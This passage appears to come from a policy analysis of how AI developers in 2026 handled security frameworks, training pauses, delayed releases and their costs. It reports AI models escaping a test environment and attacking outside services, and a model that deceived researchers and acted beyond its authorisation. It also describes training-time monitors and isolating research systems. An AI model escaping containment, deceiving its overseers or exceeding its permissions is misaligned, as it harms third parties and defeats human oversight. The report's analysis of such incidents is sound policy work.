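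Developers could not safely relax their security as soon as a government joined the regime, because weak protection would make it easier for that government to steal a model in secret while others kept to the rules. As with the hidden models that Fudenberg and Koh studied, a violation becomes more tempting the longer it can go unnoticed. Members would need some way to detect theft or secret development before they could treat one another as harmless. Until then, they would have to keep paying for much of the security that the regime was supposed to make unnecessary.

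## How developers behaved when safeguards cost them time

Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026, and GovAI feared that other companies would do the same. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their own work for safety reasons, although Karnofsky had expected competitors to exploit a pause.

### After Anthropic loosened its policy

In April, less than two months after Anthropic's rewrite, Google tightened its standard from SL2 to SL2+ for models that could seriously help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. Its examples of the extra measures include a team dedicated to insider threats, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and a round-the-clock response to intrusions.

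SL2+ still doesn't cover state attackers. But Google also suggests mock attacks that imitate "Advanced Persistent Threat (APT) groups", which security specialists often use to mean state-backed hackers. These could help it learn how its defences would fare against some states without promising to stop them.

A GovAI staff member welcomed the change in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, but criticised Google for still relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability. GovAI had hoped that competitors would copy the risk reports Anthropic introduced in February, but Google had not done so. In April, Google also did not weaken its commitments as Anthropic had, though it had less to weaken because it already presented its security levels as recommendations for the whole field.

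OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires adequate safeguards during development for a model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability, even if the company has no plans to release it. In May, OpenAI published a separate document on how it complies with laws in California and the European Union, but kept the older framework as the foundation of its approach.

That rule soon slowed OpenAI down. On 7 August, the company said it would slow development of a forthcoming model, Astra, until the right safeguards were ready, because it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing its own model over such abilities. OpenAI kept to its rule even though Anthropic had dropped a similar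 promise six months earlier.

Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, and described the revision as an expansion. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. These statements don't suggest that OpenAI will weaken the framework, but Anthropic also rewrote its policy when the old rules were about to become expensive, so the test will be whether OpenAI keeps the rule that slowed Astra.

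This is limited evidence against GovAI's fear. Google and OpenAI are only two of the eleven companies that adopted frameworks after Anthropic, and Google may have decided on its April changes before it saw Anthropic's new policy. As GovAI points out, the frameworks have also become a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so a company that weakens its framework may now have to answer to regulators. Competitors might have held firm because of the law rather than because they felt little competitive pressure.

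No developer is known to have publicly invoked an escape clause. Anthropic replaced its clause without using it. Google's silence is less informative, because its framework lets it accept weaker security without announcing it.

### What the companies held back

OpenAI and Anthropic took at least five steps in the second half of 2026 that slowed their own work.

| Step | When | Main reason | Known length |
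|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models it planned to release | Announced 18 August | Models had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies | Two weeks |
| OpenAI slowed development of GPT-6 Astra | From 7 August | Possible critical hacking abilities | About four weeks until release |
| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | September | A series of safety incidents | Not published |
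| OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Poor results in alignment tests | A later version came out in November |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model | November to January | Weight security and alignment | At least six weeks |

The August pause followed an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and attacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that work on customer products continued.

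GPT-6 Astra came out in early September. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had not announced a release date before it slowed development, so outsiders cannot tell how much the slowdown delayed the release.

OpenAI never released the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had also tried to deceive researchers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited at most about two months longer than planned for a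 new version.

Only Anthropic's delay had much to do with theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard before training the next generation of models. He did not say which attackers the improved security was meant to stop. OpenAI was mainly trying to control its own models, although some of the engineering overlaps with weight security. For example, OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet so that neither an intruder nor a model could get out by compromising a single system.

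Anthropic's delay also counts against a worry Zvi Mowshowitz raised in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that a company with no obligation to pause would not even consider it, or would not be prepared to do it. Nine months later, Anthropic postponed a major training run without being obliged to. But the company chose when to delay and for how long, so this is little evidence of what it would do if safety required a much longer delay.

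Developers also limited who could use their models, or what the models would do. In June, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking, and its head of product management told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials asked the company that month to release GPT-5.6 in stages and to let them approve access customer by customer. A restricted release can cost less than a delay because the developer still earns something from the model. It reduces misuse but does little to prevent theft, since the weights exist whether or not anyone can buy access.

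### Whether competitors slowed down too

At first, OpenAI slowed down while Anthropic carried on. Four days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios noted in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that the disagreement could put the two companies on different release schedules just as both prepared to go public.

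This fits Karnofsky's prediction that competitors would not stop when one company did, but it does not show that Anthropic exploited the pause. Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to stop. If so, the two companies faced different risks and had no reason to respond the same way.

In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow the whole field. Within weeks, OpenAI unilaterally slowed some of its work. Competitive pressure therefore did not prevent a pause of a few weeks, although it may have kept the pause short.

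In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might slow its most advanced work and hoped competitors would follow. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* pointed out that any agreement between competitors could be challenged under antitrust law. In October, Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it was to get every leading developer to agree on one.

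By the end of November, Anthropic had announced its own delay, and Amodei had called for laws to slow the most advanced AI development. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a similar appeal within hours. Citing TechCrunch, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) that their plan was less detailed and did not mention a role for government. Altman and Brockman wanted shared standards partly so that more careful companies would not be at a disadvantage.

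Both companies had now accepted some delay, which is somewhat surprising given Karnofsky's account. But they slowed down at different times and for different reasons, and neither made its delay conditional on the other's, so this was less than the joint restraint that Fudenberg and Koh modelled. These two companies were also the most likely to cooperate, since their leaders had publicly asked for a slowdown. Karnofsky was worried about companies close behind the front-runners, and there is little evidence here of how those companies responded.

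### What the delays cost

OpenAI said in August that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It later said that the September pause had done real harm to its competitive position. It gave no dollar amount for either. Experts told Forlini that the computing power needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size and does not include the delayed research.

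OpenAI did publish one figure for ongoing overhead. Its new system for monitoring models during training and testing adds about 20% to the computing power used for the monitored work, while Anthropic's latest misuse classifiers add about 1%. Both systems save the checks that need more computing power for suspicious cases, but OpenAI's checks examine a model's reasoning and whole sequences of its actions. If the monitored work took up a quarter of OpenAI's computing power, the monitoring would add about 5% to the total.

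The disruption to research was probably the longer-lasting burden. After the attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then decided task by task what could resume. In mid-August, a significant number of tasks involving Astra were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety research first, so work to make models more capable was delayed more. This is the closest public example of a leading developer having to isolate research systems already in use, though OpenAI was not trying to reach SL4.

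There is little sign that the slowdown drove customers away. After GPT-6 Astra came out, people used it so heavily that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). However, a company that is short of computing power loses less from a late release than one with capacity to spare, because it could not have served many more customers anyway.

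OpenAI also had other models to sell, having launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna about a week before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. When a company releases models this often, skipping one leaves only a short gap. By November, OpenAI was still saying in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, but it gave no figure for lost revenue.

Anthropic's six-week delay will take longer to assess because it postponed pretraining, the first stage of building a model. Customers will not notice until the finished model would have gone on sale, and Anthropic can keep selling and improving its existing models in the meantime. It also moved more than 100 employees to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*), which could slow its research for longer than six weeks.

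Slowing down can also have commercial benefits. Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI by August, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Replacing them would also have taken time, so counting only lost training days overstates the net loss from the delay. State-level security might not bring the same benefit, because researchers who welcome a pause might still resent travel restrictions and repeated screening.

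### How large a lead was at stake

Whether six weeks is a long delay depends on how far ahead the developer is. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had been three months ahead of its nearest American competitor, the delay would have used up nearly half its lead. He estimated that the usual lead over Chinese models was no more than 6–12 months.

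Independent estimates are similar or somewhat shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to compare the best publicly available models with those whose weights anyone can download. On 3 December, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that the gap in hacking ability was six to seven months.

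These gaps also indicate how much a state would gain by stealing a model that is already on the market. If the state can legally download an equally capable model three months later, stealing one gains it about three months. This supports the argument from marginal risk, but less so for hacking, where the gap is about twice as long and a few months' head start could matter a lot. The estimates also leave out unreleased models. A thief who took Astra in August would have had abilities that nobody could yet buy.

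Whether a security delay is worthwhile also depends on the size of the lead. Under the break-even test for a secure lead, a six-week delay (about 1.4 months) is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by more than 1.4 divided by the lead over the likely thief, measured in months.

| Lead over the likely thief | Fall in the chance of theft needed to justify six weeks |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 46 percentage points |
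| 6 months | 23 percentage points |
| 12 months | 12 percentage points |

Anthropic also used the six weeks to work on alignment, so security did not have to justify the whole delay. But with a lead of only three months, even a short delay uses up more of the lead than it protects unless it improves security a lot. The case for such a delay would then depend mainly on the harm a stolen model could do.

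Six weeks is also far less than the years of delay Karnofsky thought state-level security could require. A one-year pause would use up any lead in the table. The 2026 delays are evidence that a leading developer can survive losing a few weeks, but they don't test his claim about delays of years.

### What a better comparison would need

OpenAI and Anthropic chose when to slow down, so it is hard to know what the delays caused. A company is more likely to accept a delay that would do it little harm. It may also hold back a model that would have sold badly anyway. GPT-6.1 Astra deceived researchers and exceeded its instructions, and businesses might not have trusted it even if OpenAI had released it. The cost of holding back a good product for security reasons is therefore hard to estimate from the cost of cancelling a faulty one.

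Any of several other changes at the time could explain why companies slowed down or why customers tolerated it. The US government was developing a process for reviewing new models, employees were resigning and signing public statements, and the escape of OpenAI's models had made safety affect companies' commercial reputations.

Comparing a delayed developer's sales with those of a similar competitor over the same weeks would remove the effect of changes common to both, but it could overstate the cost of the delay. In a market with so few companies, the delay also changes the competitor's sales. Suppose the delayed company's market share falls from 40% to 38% because some customers move to its only rival, whose share rises from 60% to 62%. The difference between the two changes is four percentage points, twice the share the delayed company lost.

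Comparing customers of the same company would avoid most of this problem. If a developer gave some businesses a new model several weeks before others, as the US government wanted OpenAI to do with GPT-5.6, it could check whether the businesses that waited were more likely to cancel or spend less. The order would have to be random, or at least unrelated to how much each customer needed the model. The comparison would be unreliable if officials approved the most important or trusted customers first.

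Lost research time would have to be measured separately, since a company can keep all its customers and still fall behind. A developer could compare research teams with and without new security rules, choosing at random which teams start first. Anthropic has already measured how isolated prototypes affect typical tasks. It could publish the percentage slowdown without revealing how its defences work, and say how much of the six-week delay was spent on security.
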